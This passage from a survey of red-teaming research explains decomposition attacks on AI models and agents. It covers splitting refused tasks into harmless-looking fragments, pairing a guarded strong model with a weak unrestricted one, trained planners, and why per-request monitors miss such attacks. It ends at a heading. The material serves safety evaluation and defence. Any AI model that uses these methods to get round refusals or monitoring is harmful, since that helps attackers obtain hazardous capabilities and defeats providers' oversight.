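# Decomposition attacks in the red teaming of tool-using AI agents: how the tests are built and what they show

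## What a decomposition attack is and what a test of one must show

A decomposition attack misuses an AI system by splitting a task the system would refuse into steps that each look acceptable and together complete the task. The original is the whole task, the steps are fragments, and the person or other model that does the splitting is the planner. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) described the attack under this name for models that answer questions. Researchers have since applied it to agents, partly because real attackers already work this way. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites an espionage campaign of November 2025 whose operators divided a cyberattack into subtasks for the coding agent Claude Code.

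An agent is a language model with tools. Software around the model lets it read files, query a database, send messages or run code, and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step. Developers train most such models to decline harmful requests, and an agent built on a model trained this way is called a refusal-trained agent. Within a session, the model can use the conversation so far, but a new session starts without it. Any changes the agent made to files carry over to the new session. Some agents also hand parts of a job to subagents, which are separate runs of a model that may receive only the instructions for their own part.

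Providers add monitors, programs that inspect the traffic between user and agent. The simplest is a guard model, a classifier that labels a single request or answer as safe or unsafe. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes the standard monitor as a language model that reads the agent's current context and scores how suspicious each new request is, from 0 to 1. According to the paper, such monitors generally do well when the misuse occurs within one context. But if an attacker sends each fragment from a different account, each context contains only one fragment.

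### Three numbers and their sum

A company might have three shops and keep each shop's sales for the last quarter in a separate file. The figures, in thousands, are 41, 17 and 32. Staff may give any single figure to anyone who asks, but the total is confidential until the company publishes its results. An agent that answers questions about the files has been given both rules. When someone asks for the total, it declines, but it gives them the first shop's figure, as the rules allow. The same person then opens two more sessions, asks for one of the remaining figures in each, and adds up all three on paper.

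If an outsider knows beforehand only that each figure is a whole number from 0 to 99, the total could be anything from 0 to 297.

| Request | What a per-request filter sees | What a reader of all requests so far sees | Totals still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any | nothing | nothing | 298 |
| First file | one permitted figure | 41 | 199 |
| Second file | one permitted figure | 41 + 17 = 58 | 100 |
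| Third file | one permitted figure | 58 + 32 = 90 | 1 |

The filter passes three requests, and each verdict is correct on its own. Better training on single requests would not help, because the third request is the same kind of request as the first. The filter could block every shop figure, but that would withhold information the company is happy to give out. Someone who reads all three requests together can see that one person now has every component of the confidential number. That reader must still judge whether the person means harm, since an honest customer comparing the three shops would send the same requests.

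Fragments do not have to resemble one another as they do here. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example of a robotics project that a user splits into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions share hardly any vocabulary, so even a defender who keeps every session has to work out which ones belong together. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for the operational safety of coding agents, is not about decomposition attacks, but it also found harm arising from a sequence of individually plausible actions. This occurred in 21.0% of usable runs on average, ranging from 5.7% to 37.6% across models.

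Security specialists knew of the problem long before language models. The IADC Lexicon's entry *Data Aggregation*, adapted from a US government glossary, covers cases where combined data are more sensitive than any single element and the person combining them had no right to the whole. In *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) studied attackers who combine separately anonymised releases about the same people. They point out that removing names is not enough, because an attacker can identify someone by matching postcode, gender and date of birth against the voter register.

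### Safety as a limit on what many answers release

Glukhov and colleagues used an argument from that privacy literature to criticize the usual way of testing a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a forbidden answer out of it. For each request, such a test defines a set of outputs that the model must never produce, and scores an attack 1 if the output is in that set and 0 if it is not. The agent with the three files is perfectly secure by that standard because it never prints the total, even though the total has leaked.

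They therefore distinguish two attackers. A security adversary wants the model to emit a particular forbidden output. An inferential adversary wants to learn something, whether or not any single answer contains it. The number of messages does not distinguish them, because some jailbreaks also stretch over a long conversation, and others break up the wording of a request. These jailbreaks still end with the model producing the forbidden text, which an output filter could catch, while a decomposition attack may never produce such text.

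To score the second attacker, Glukhov and colleagues compare what the attacker believes before and after. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer of a forbidden question at the start, and $p_1$ the probability after a series of exchanges with the model. The impermissible information leakage is

$$\text{IIL} = p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

The logarithm measures how much the exchanges changed the attacker's belief. The factor in front gives less weight to changes that leave the attacker ignorant. With natural logarithms, going from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 1.98, while going from 0.001 to 0.009 scores only 0.02, although both are ninefold gains.

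Their experiment used multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry from WMDP, a public test set used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and kept only questions that a guard model flagged as unsafe. A small model acted as the attacker, writing subquestions and sending them to a larger model, while the same guard model screened inputs and outputs. For comparison, the small model also ran PAIR, an automated jailbreak. In biology, with Mistral-7B as the attacker, average leakage was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for PAIR, and the guard model raised 0.34 flags per decomposition attack and 1.15 per PAIR attack. A typical attack had six exchanges. Decomposition's advantage in leakage was statistically significant in three of the four pairings of attacker and subject area, but not for Mistral-7B in chemistry (p = 0.317).

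In the theoretical half of the paper, a provider must guarantee that expected leakage over k exchanges stays below some limit, whatever the attacker asks and whatever the attacker already believed (within a stated range of starting beliefs). Limiting each answer's leakage to ε does not limit the series to kε, so the proof adds a second term for the dependence between answers. The shop example shows why this term is needed. Each figure alone barely narrows the total, but the three together reveal far more than the sum of what each reveals alone, because once the total is fixed, any two figures determine the third.

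Glukhov and colleagues also construct a mechanism that keeps leakage within a cap by returning the model's real answer with some probability and an empty string otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst single answer could leak 1 unit and the provider will tolerate a total of 0.5 units over ten answers. If the dependence term is zero, each answer may leak 0.05 units, so the mechanism must withhold nineteen answers in twenty. Honest users lose the same share of answers wherever the provider applies the mechanism. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under any mechanism that respects the cap, an honest user can learn a lot only if the question lies far from the forbidden ones or the answers push an attacker towards permitted conclusions.

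I don't expect anyone to run a product this way, and the paper acknowledges that even computing the worst case over all combinations of questions is hard.

Later testers kept the new definition of success. For agents, they had to replace the measure, because a belief about a multiple-choice answer does not describe a deleted record or a sent message. They now check whether the files, database rows and messages that the harmful task would produce are there when the agent stops.

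### Four conditions for a valid test

An agent can complete split tasks more often than whole ones without having fallen for a decomposition attack. Kothamasu and colleagues set out criteria for their benchmark, DecompBench, and *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives criteria for a set of questions. Together, these give four conditions, each of which guards against a different misreading.

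A test must show that the agent refuses the whole task when asked directly. Otherwise there is no refusal for splitting to bypass, and the test measures only whether smaller steps are easier. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions without refusing. Where a model was willing to answer directly, splitting the question made the results worse. They count this against Glukhov and colleagues' experiment, which used questions from the same set. The objection is only partly fair, because a guard model had flagged every question in that experiment. The filter therefore blocked the direct question even where the model itself might have answered.

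Each fragment must be acceptable on its own, because a fragment that reveals the harm makes the result misleading whether the agent refuses it or carries it out. If the agent refuses, the tester has recorded an ordinary refusal, and the agent looks better at resisting split tasks than it is. If the agent complies, the tester credits decomposition with a success that came from weak refusal training. Kothamasu and colleagues suspect this flaw in tests that split tasks taken from older benchmarks. They screened their own fragments with three guard models, which were given each fragment without the whole task or the neighbouring fragments.

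A guard model's approval is weak evidence that a step is harmless on its own, since the model may be poor at detecting harm. *SEAM* (2026) checks this more carefully, in a test where the danger of confirming a booking appears only when an agent combines facts from several web pages. *SEAM* asked a model whether proceeding was safe, first with single screens and then with the full set. It also showed single pages to human annotators, who flagged 2 of 144 pages found only in the harmful versions and 3 of 144 found only in the harmless ones. Because the annotators flagged pages from the harmless versions about as often, the two flags don't suggest that single pages reveal the danger.

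The fragments must together be enough to achieve the attacker's goal. Suppose the planner in the shop example forgets the third file. The agent answers both requests, but the total stays secret, and a careless reader of the results concludes that the agent is safe. Brown and colleagues address part of this problem by keeping only questions on which several strong models, willing to answer, gave the same answer. This makes it likely that the whole task has a solution, but it doesn't show that a particular list of fragments leads to it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses split tasks of three to thirteen requests and marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable, which would be the third in the shop example.

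Finally, a weak model without safeguards must be unable to do the task by itself. If it can, an attacker does not need the guarded agent, and there is no misuse uplift, which is the capability the strong model adds beyond what the weak one already has. Kothamasu and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusal training removed. It refused none of their 253 whole tasks but completed none of them.

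That control is a low bar. In the same study, Qwen3-Coder-30B, whose weights anyone can download, completed 15.7% of the whole tasks in a single request. For those tasks, an attacker needs neither a planner nor a closed model. Brown and colleagues defend the weak baseline by arguing that open models have trailed proprietary ones by at least six months. They add that a provider's faster hardware or better tools can help an attacker even when the models are equal. Both points are reasonable, but the first makes the condition depend on when the test is run, so a task that meets it this year may fail it next year even if the task is unchanged.

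### Reading the scores

Kothamasu and colleagues define three scores that suit most agent tests. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent fully reaches the harmful end state. The refusal rate is the share in which it declines the whole task or, when the task is split, at least one fragment. A capability failure is a task that the agent neither refused nor completed.

Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 split tasks, and the agent completes 60 and refuses 10. The attack success rate is 60%, the refusal rate is 10%, and the other 30 tasks are capability failures. Refusals account for only 10 of the 40 failed attacks. The other 30 failures offer no lasting protection, because a more competent agent might complete those tasks. Some may not be the agent's fault. Capability failure covers every task that was neither completed nor refused, so it includes failures caused by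 a planner's incomplete list of fragments as well as those caused by an agent's clumsy database query.

The subtraction works only if no task is both completed and refused. If 6 of the 60 completed tasks above also contained a refusal, there would be 36 capability failures, not 30. Kothamasu and colleagues report no such overlap in their benchmark, but other tests allow it. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful once the agent calls a harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found a refusal in 5–28% of the successes it scored, so it adds a "committed" success rate, which counts only attacks during which the agent never refuses. Which rate is better depends on whether a refusal can still prevent the damage, which it can't if a tool call has already sent a message.

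Refusal rates also depend on whether testers count refusals per fragment or per task. If an agent refused each fragment independently with a probability of 2%, it would refuse about 11% of six-fragment tasks, because a task counts as refused if any fragment is refused.

Counting partial refusals as refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. Liao and colleagues had eight models answer the subquestions of 600 harmful goals and sorted the answers into hard refusals, partial refusals and non-refusals. GPT-5.2 gave hard refusals in 1.80% of cases and partial refusals in 19.23%, the highest partial rate of the eight. Yet its answers remained competitive when judges compared how useful the recombined results were for the harmful goal.

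A provider's filter can also end a run before the agent answers. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in company settings, counts these blocks separately. There were 10 in 13,500 runs, eight of them on one test item, and removing them changed no model's safety rank. If a filter stops more runs, counting its blocks as refusals attributes the provider's protection to the model and overstates how safe the model would be without the filter.

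## Human planners and model planners: combining a safe model with a weak one

In the shop example, the agent read out three figures and a person added them up. The addition was trivial, but the agent would have refused to do it. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) tested what happens when a second AI model takes over that step.

The attacker has two models: a strong one that refuses harmful requests, and a much less capable one that answers almost anything. The attacker sends hard, harmless work to the strong model and easy, harmful work to the weak one. Because the strong model never receives the openly harmful fragments, the attacker can decompose even tasks that can't be divided into harmless steps alone.

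In the paper's formal version, the attacker has a set of models. At turn $n$ it reads everything so far, picks a model $m_n$ and a prompt $x_n$, and receives the output $o_n = m_n(x_n)$. A function $r$ equals 1 if an output is the harmful result the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. The attacker wins if it reaches $r(o_n) = 1$ within a fixed number of turns. If the set contains only one model, this is the usual single-model test. Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a task if it fails to accomplish the task by itself, so a model can count as safe because it refuses or because it is incompetent.

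### Two kinds of planner

For some types of task, the researchers split the task themselves. They worked out which part needed skill and which needed only a model willing to do it, and wrote one strategy for the whole set. For other types, where people find it hard to see a natural split, the weak model did the planning. It proposed three harmless tasks related to the original task, and the strong model solved them. The weak model then attempted the original task with those solutions in its context.

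Suppose someone wants a funny guide to a mountain cycling route. The strong model can describe the route accurately but has a rule against jokes, and the weak model can joke but gets the directions wrong. A human planner would have the strong model write the guide and the weak model add the jokes. A model planner would have the strong model write guides to three other routes, which the weak model would use as examples while writing the whole guide itself. These requests are not strictly fragments of the task, because guides to other routes can't be combined into the one the user wants.

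Humans planned the tasks that called for code with a deliberate security flaw (300 tasks) and explicit images (three sets of 100). Models planned the tasks that called for hacking scripts (130 tasks) and tweets meant to lower someone's opinion of a politician (100 aimed at one reader and 100 at a pair of readers).

The strong models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. The weak ones, all with downloadable weights, were three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5. Jones and colleagues queried the closed models in April and May 2024. Developers have since replaced these models, so the results don't measure current systems.

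### Success rates in spring 2024

The table gives success rates in per cent for selected pairings. In the column "weak model, split", the weak model did every step itself, so this column shows what splitting achieves without a strong model.

| Task | Planner | Weak and strong model | Weak model, one request | Weak model, split | Strong model, one request | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
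| Flawed code | person | Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Flawed code | person | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 24.3 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
| Images, everyday activities | person | Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 |
| Images, unrealistic settings | person | Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| Images, unusual poses | person | Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 54.0 |
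| Hacking scripts | model | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Tweets, one reader | model | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 47.3 | 68.0 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
| Tweets, two readers | model | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 17.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 33.7 |

The results for Llama 2 70B show most clearly that splitting the task reduced refusals, while Opus's skill raised the success rate. When asked for flawed code in one request, Llama 2 70B refused 46.3% of the time. When it did every step of the split task itself, refusals fell to 3.0%, but only 3.3% of its attempts succeeded. When Opus did the harmless part, refusals were 1.7% and success rose to 42.7%.

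On its own, Opus refused all the flawed-code tasks even when they were split, because one step was still openly harmful. Llama 2 13B refused 83.7% of the time even when Opus had done the harmless part, and that combination succeeded in only 4.0% of tasks, compared with 10.0% for the smaller Llama 2 7B. Such refusals are poor protection, though, since anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusal training.

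The tweet results are much weaker evidence. The paper reports that combining models improved scores by 5% for one reader and 33% for two, but these figures are relative to the weak model's score with a split. The gains are 3.7 and 8.4 percentage points. The paper gives an error of about 2.6 points on each of the one-reader scores, so chance could explain the smaller gain. GPT-4 also simulated the readers, by predicting how the owners of real accounts from a Russian disinformation operation would react.

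GPT-4 also judged the code and scripts by reading them. Jones and colleagues considered it too expensive to have experts label all 12,000 outputs, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help. They argue that a judge's mistakes should affect single models and combinations alike. But if the judge mistakes polished code for working code, it may favor combinations, because the strong model's contribution would make the code more polished. Such a bias could hardly explain a rise from 3% to 43%, but it could explain part of the rise from 11% to 22% on hacking scripts. The researchers labelled the images by hand, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one.

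### Why the results cannot rank the planners

No type of task had both a human and a model planner; the researchers used the model planner where people find it hard to see how to split the task. The weak models also varied, with Llama 2 used in the code test but not the script test because the strong models' solutions would not fit in its context. The human planner left the weak model with one easy part of the task, whereas the model planner left it with the whole task. Comparing the 54% for one set of images with the 71.7% for tweets is therefore weak evidence of whether humans or models plan better.

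A fair comparison would give both planners the same tasks, the same two models and the same number of calls to the strong model, and would limit what the human contributes. Jones and colleagues point out that a person who can already produce the harmful output could simply have a model copy it, which would make any model look open to misuse. Testers can avoid this by fixing one strategy in advance for each type of task. A person who revised the plan after every answer would be a more realistic attacker, but some of the success would then be due to that person rather than the models.

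Research on jailbreaks suggests that whether human or model planners do better would depend on the task. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. Automation helped most on challenges that required systematic exploration, while manual work sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), the most capable model attackers perform as well as experienced human testers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) cautions that average success rates can mislead, because human skill varies widely and automated attackers often make orders of magnitude more attempts. My guess is that people may be better at finding a good way to split a task, since this may be closer to creative reasoning than to search.

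### The case against testing models singly

Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing a harmful output, so testing models one at a time misses part of the risk. The code test supports this conclusion. Opus refused every harmful request and contributed only ordinary programming of the kind developers routinely ask for. As with the shop figures, better refusal training would not have helped.

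There is less evidence elsewhere that the strong model's work was harmless. Kothamasu and colleagues screened their fragments with three guard models, but Jones and colleagues report no similar check. When a model did the planning, Jones and colleagues told the weak model to propose harmless tasks and relied on it to comply. For two of the three image sets, they also shaped their requests to DALL-E 3 to make the later step easier. A provider might object to such requests if it knew their purpose, but it would have no way to know.

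The "safe models" in the title are not always safe by the paper's own definition. Mistral 7B completed 24.3% of the flawed-code tasks in a single request, so the attacker didn't need a second model for those tasks. Llama 2 70B and Stable Diffusion fit the term better.

Jones and colleagues argue against defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce harmful output. That definition would make Opus safe and Mistral unsafe, and would hold whoever released Mistral responsible. They object that it would also make a spell-checker unsafe, since a spell-checker corrects harmful text without refusing. And it would count a new model as safe even if attackers could combine it with existing open models to gain unprecedented abilities. The dispute is partly about who is responsible, which an experiment can't settle. Under either definition, a test of Opus alone would have recorded 0% and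 a test of Llama 2 70B alone about 3%, and neither would have predicted the 43% recorded when the two were combined.

A harder objection is that the argument applies to anything useful, including a textbook. The experiment has no control in which the weak model gets help from a textbook, a web search or a better open model, so it can't show how much an attacker would lose without Opus. The helper didn't have to be the best model available, since Llama 2 70B still succeeded in 39.0% of the flawed-code tasks with help from Haiku, the least capable of the three Claude models. Jones and colleagues accept that many helpful abilities can also aid misuse, and they want developers to weigh the benefits against the risks, so they aren't arguing for withholding every capable model.

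Measuring a model's marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the tools people already have, would answer part of this objection. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't measure this systematically. Combinations make the measurement harder because the baseline changes with every release. If twenty models are already available, the next one creates twenty new pairs. An unchanged model can also become more useful to attackers when another company releases a model that complements it. For this reason, Jones and colleagues want developers to keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

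Monitoring is limited in a similar way, because the attacker can run the weak model on a private computer. A provider that keeps every request to the strong model still sees only the harmless part. The equivalent in the shop example would be getting the third figure from another source. Someone reading the agent's requests would see 41 and 17 and correctly conclude that 100 totals were still possible. Jones and colleagues suggest that platforms could look for the finished product instead, for instance by scanning uploaded code for flaws. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, require many organisations to take part and miss anything the attacker never uploads.

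### When the weak model catches up

Combining models pays only if the strong one can do something the weak one can't. Brown and colleagues build this into their measure of misuse uplift by subtracting the weak model's success rate from that of the attack:

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $T$ is a set of tasks. They criticise earlier decomposition tests, including this one, for using tasks that strong models answer without refusing or that people have to check by hand. The complaint about refusals doesn't fit the code and script tests, where Opus refused at least 98.5% of direct requests. But the code test does break the condition that a weak model must be unable to do the task by itself, since Mistral 7B managed about a quarter of the tasks alone.

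In the code results, adding Opus raised the success rate by 39 points for Llama 2 70B, 25 for Mistral 7B and only 6 for Mixtral, compared with the better of each weak model's scores on its own. Mixtral had started highest, but Mistral 7B had the highest success rate with Opus, at 49.7%.

Jones and colleagues expect this kind of misuse to grow as both strong and weak models improve. It is plausible that attackers will succeed more often overall, but the strong model's share of that success could shrink. If the strong model's developer measured only that model's contribution, it would then report falling risk while attackers succeeded more often. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, recommends considering absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even if no single release adds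 much.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the gap between open-weight and frontier closed models has narrowed considerably. It cites an OpenAI test from August 2025 on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk, in which the open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model. On such a test, combining the two models would add little to what the open-weight model can do alone.

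That result covers only one subject, however, and a gap that has closed on easy tasks can remain on harder ones. In the tweet experiment, Opus helped more when the weak model had to persuade two readers at once. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on a guarded model's harmless answers could close about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted strong one on hazardous chemistry tasks, and that more capable guarded models helped more. Jones and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound, since an attacker could also train the planner or have a weak model direct a stronger one over many calls. Later researchers have tried both.

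A guarded model can offer more than skill. Jones and colleagues note that models may also differ in their tools and in the information they can reach. In the shop example, even a very weak model can add three numbers, but it needs the agent because only the agent can open the files. Better open models would not change that.

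## Measuring what a guarded model adds to an attacker's success

To measure how much a guarded model helps an attacker, a tester has to know what the attacker could do without it. Brown and colleagues built a question set for this comparison, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). The questions are multiple-choice and mostly on biology, and the models answer them without tools. BSD also tests whether a stateful defence, which keeps evidence from a user's earlier requests, detects an attack.

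Misuse uplift is an attack's success rate minus the weak model's success rate on its own. The subtraction matters a good deal in a multiple-choice test, because random guessing among four options scores about 25%. A strong model that refuses every question scores 0%, so its uplift is negative until the attacker finds a way around the refusals. The definition allows any use of the strong model, so simply asking it harmful questions counts as an attack if it answers them.

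### Questions that are refused, hard and answerable

Questions that the weak model can already answer can't show much uplift. If the weak model scores 85%, even a perfect attack adds only 15 percentage points. Brown and colleagues found this problem in HarmBench, an older collection of harmful requests. Most of the models they tried, including weak ones, scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime requests after a simple jailbreak.

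The strong model must also refuse the question, which rules out the WMDP questions. Tests of detectors need this condition too, because there is nothing to detect in a question that the provider evidently considers acceptable. Some strong model without safeguards must also be able to answer the question. Otherwise every attack fails, and the guarded model looks safe only because the question is too hard.

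Few existing questions are both hard and refused by models. Hard questions mostly come from ordinary science, which models discuss freely, while the requests in jailbreak tests tend to be easy. Brown and colleagues searched difficult academic questions and standard jailbreak requests and found none that met both requirements, so they had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones on the same topics, and then filtered the results.

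### From 4,800 candidates to 50

| Filter | Questions it kept | Number left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all candidates | 4,800 | |
| Answerable | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all gave the same answer | 4,042 | 84% |
| Refused | Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused | 1,227 | 30% |
| Hard | two weaker open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, answered wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 | 4% |

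The paper's appendix gives a different starting number: 7,500 candidates, in three rounds of 3,000, 2,000 and 2,500. The rounds left 15, 26 and 16 questions, and the researchers then removed seven that resembled others. Both accounts end at 50 questions, so the discrepancy changes only the survival rate, which is 0.7% by the appendix's count and 1.0% by the other. The same pipeline also produced 15 questions on cybersecurity.

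The first filter also supplies the answer key, because Brown and colleagues treat an answer as correct when the three strong models agree on it. The last filter makes errors in that key more serious. Suppose the agreed answer is wrong for 2% of the 1,227 questions, or about 25 of them. A weak model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong, so these questions are more likely than others to pass as hard. If 10 of the 25 got through, a fifth of the final set would have the wrong key. The 2% and the 10 are invented, but any filter that keeps only 4% of its input can concentrate a rare error this way.

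There is some evidence that the key is mostly sound. The researchers ranked ten models by general ability in biology, estimated from their scores on several test sets, and compared this ranking with the one on BSD. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means that the two orders are identical, compared with only 0.11 for the WMDP biology questions. Random errors in the key would have weakened the BSD correlation, but errors that strong models share would not, because a strong model that made the same mistake would get credit for it.

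In the filtering, the researchers used Claude to determine which questions counted as refused. They then tested it as a target, so its low scores on direct questions are partly a product of the selection. They also used Qwen2.5-7B to help determine which questions were hard and then as the weak model, which lowers its baseline and raises the uplift. GPT-5 was not used in the filtering and answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, which is better evidence that a cautious model would refuse them.

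### Decomposition against four jailbreaks

In the attack, Qwen2.5-7B splits a question into fragments, sends them to the strong model and uses the replies to choose an option. This follows Jones and colleagues, who also used a weak model for both the planning and the final step. Brown and colleagues compared the attack with four automated jailbreaks. Three try to get the answer in a single exchange, and the fourth works towards it over several turns. Every method had twelve calls to the strong model per question.

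The table gives the percentage of the 50 biology questions that each method answered correctly. The third column shows the score of the jailbreak that did best on each model.

| Strong model | Direct question | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition | Decomposition with trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
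| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

With the untrained planner, decomposition beat the best jailbreak only on GPT-5. With the trained planner, it also did so on o3 and GPT-4o. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, all four jailbreaks did better than decomposition with either planner. Comparing one method with the best of four slightly disadvantages decomposition, but the results don't support a general claim that it is the stronger attack.

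Brown and colleagues attribute the pattern to how strictly each model refuses. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the whole questions but 48.3% of the fragments, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% and 42.0%. Splitting a question therefore gets information from a strict model that a single request would not. A permissive model lets more jailbreaks through, and once jailbroken, the strong model answers the question itself, whereas decomposition leaves a small model to produce the final answer from partial replies alone.

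Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits this account less well. It refused direct questions almost as consistently as GPT-5, yet the best jailbreak worked at least as well on it as decomposition did. A model that refuses direct questions can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Decomposition seems to have a clear advantage only when the model resists both direct questions and jailbreaks, and GPT-5 is the only example of that in the table.

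Some of decomposition's advantage on GPT-5 also comes from the scoring. A refused jailbreak counts as a wrong answer, but decomposition always ends with the weak model choosing an option, so it can score by guessing even if the strong model has refused every fragment. An attacker whose jailbreak was refused could guess too. If every failed jailbreak against GPT-5 ended in a refusal and the attacker then guessed among four options, the best jailbreak's score would rise from 18.7% to about 39%, and the gap would shrink from 27 points to 6. The 39% is an upper limit, because some of the failures may have been wrong answers rather than refusals.

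The test set has only 50 questions, so each is worth two percentage points. The paper reports errors of at most about 3 points, which is too small to include the effect of which questions were chosen. For a score near 45%, that effect could add an error of as much as 7 points. It matters less when comparing methods, because they all used the same questions, but the gap between 46.7% and 46.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is still too small to show that either method is better.

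Decomposition also produced uplift on the cybersecurity questions, but less. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the models refusing far fewer of these questions in the first place.

### Uplift over which weak model?

Subtracting the weak model's own success rate from the rates in the table changes the ranking. The weak model scored close to guessing, so its rate can be approximated as 25%. Against that baseline, decomposition on GPT-5 raises the attacker's success rate by about 20 points, while the best jailbreak lowers it by 6, so the attacker would have done better to guess. Asking o3-mini directly, with no attack, raises it by 53 points. An attacker who can choose between providers therefore gains more from a permissive model than from a clever attack on a strict one.

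A more serious objection is that the baseline model is weaker than those some attackers can run. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 helped set the answer key, so by construction they give the expected answer to every question in the set. Both have downloadable weights. An attacker who can run either one does not need a guarded model, and the uplift over that attacker is zero or negative. The 20-point uplift on GPT-5 applies only to an attacker limited to a model about as capable as Qwen2.5-7B.

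Brown and colleagues repeated the attack with stronger open models in place of Qwen and report similar uplift. They also argue that the measurement would stay useful if open models caught up with closed ones. A closed model would still run on the provider's faster hardware, and it might reason more consistently over a long task than an open model with wider knowledge. Both advantages could matter to an attacker, but scores on short multiple-choice questions don't measure them.

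### More fragments and a trained planner

The researchers tested how finely a planner should split a question, using Mixtral-8x22B as the weak model and GPT-4.1 as the strong one. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of fragments when GPT-4.1 answered them, but not when Mixtral answered them itself, so the improvement came from the strong model's replies rather than the extra steps.

They also trained a planner on harmless questions split into fragments. This raised the success rate on six of the seven strong models, by 5 points on GPT-5 and by 17 on o3. The rate fell slightly on o3-mini, which answered most questions even when they were asked directly. The gains might have come from biology that the planner learned in training, so the researchers also ran the attack without a strong model, using an untrained Qwen to answer the fragments. Depending on the number of fragments, accuracy was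 29.6% to 32.4% with the trained planner and 27.6% to 33.2% with the untrained one. The training had therefore improved the planner's questions but barely changed its knowledge of biology.

Those control runs also give a stricter baseline for measuring what GPT-5 contributed. When Qwen split the questions and answered the fragments itself, it scored a few points above guessing. Compared with that score, GPT-5's replies added 12 to 18 points to the untrained planner's result.

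On the WMDP biology questions, which the strong model answers without refusing, splitting a question gave lower accuracy than asking it directly. This suggests that the benefit of splitting does not come from making models work through more intermediate steps, which often improves their answers to hard questions. If it did, splitting should have helped here too. Splitting avoids refusals but loses information, because the strong model never sees the whole question and the weak model has to piece the answer together.

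Brown and colleagues' experiment on fragment counts doesn't show that an attacker needed to split the questions. They present it as the case in which the strong model refuses, but the strong model was GPT-4.1, which had written the questions and answered all of them during the filtering. Asking GPT-4.1 directly would presumably have worked better than any number of fragments. Accuracy did rise with the number of fragments, which shows that more fragments give the weak model more of the strong model's knowledge.

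### Fragments that the model refused

GPT-5 refused more than half of the fragments. Kothamasu and colleagues count an agent's whole task as refused if the agent refuses any one fragment, and under that rule nearly all of these attacks would have failed. If GPT-5 refused fragments independently at the observed rate, it would refuse at least one fragment in 89% of questions split into three, and in almost every question split into twelve.

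The attack still works because two replies out of four may be enough to rule out the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. Brown and colleagues also retried refused fragments with a jailbreak, on an easier set of 126 questions with a small Llama model as the target. This got every fragment answered but raised the success rate only from 84% to 87%.

Frequent refusals also help the provider. When a user is refused several times on related questions within an hour, the pattern gives the provider evidence that no single fragment contains, but the provider can use it only if it keeps a record for each user.

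### Detecting single prompts

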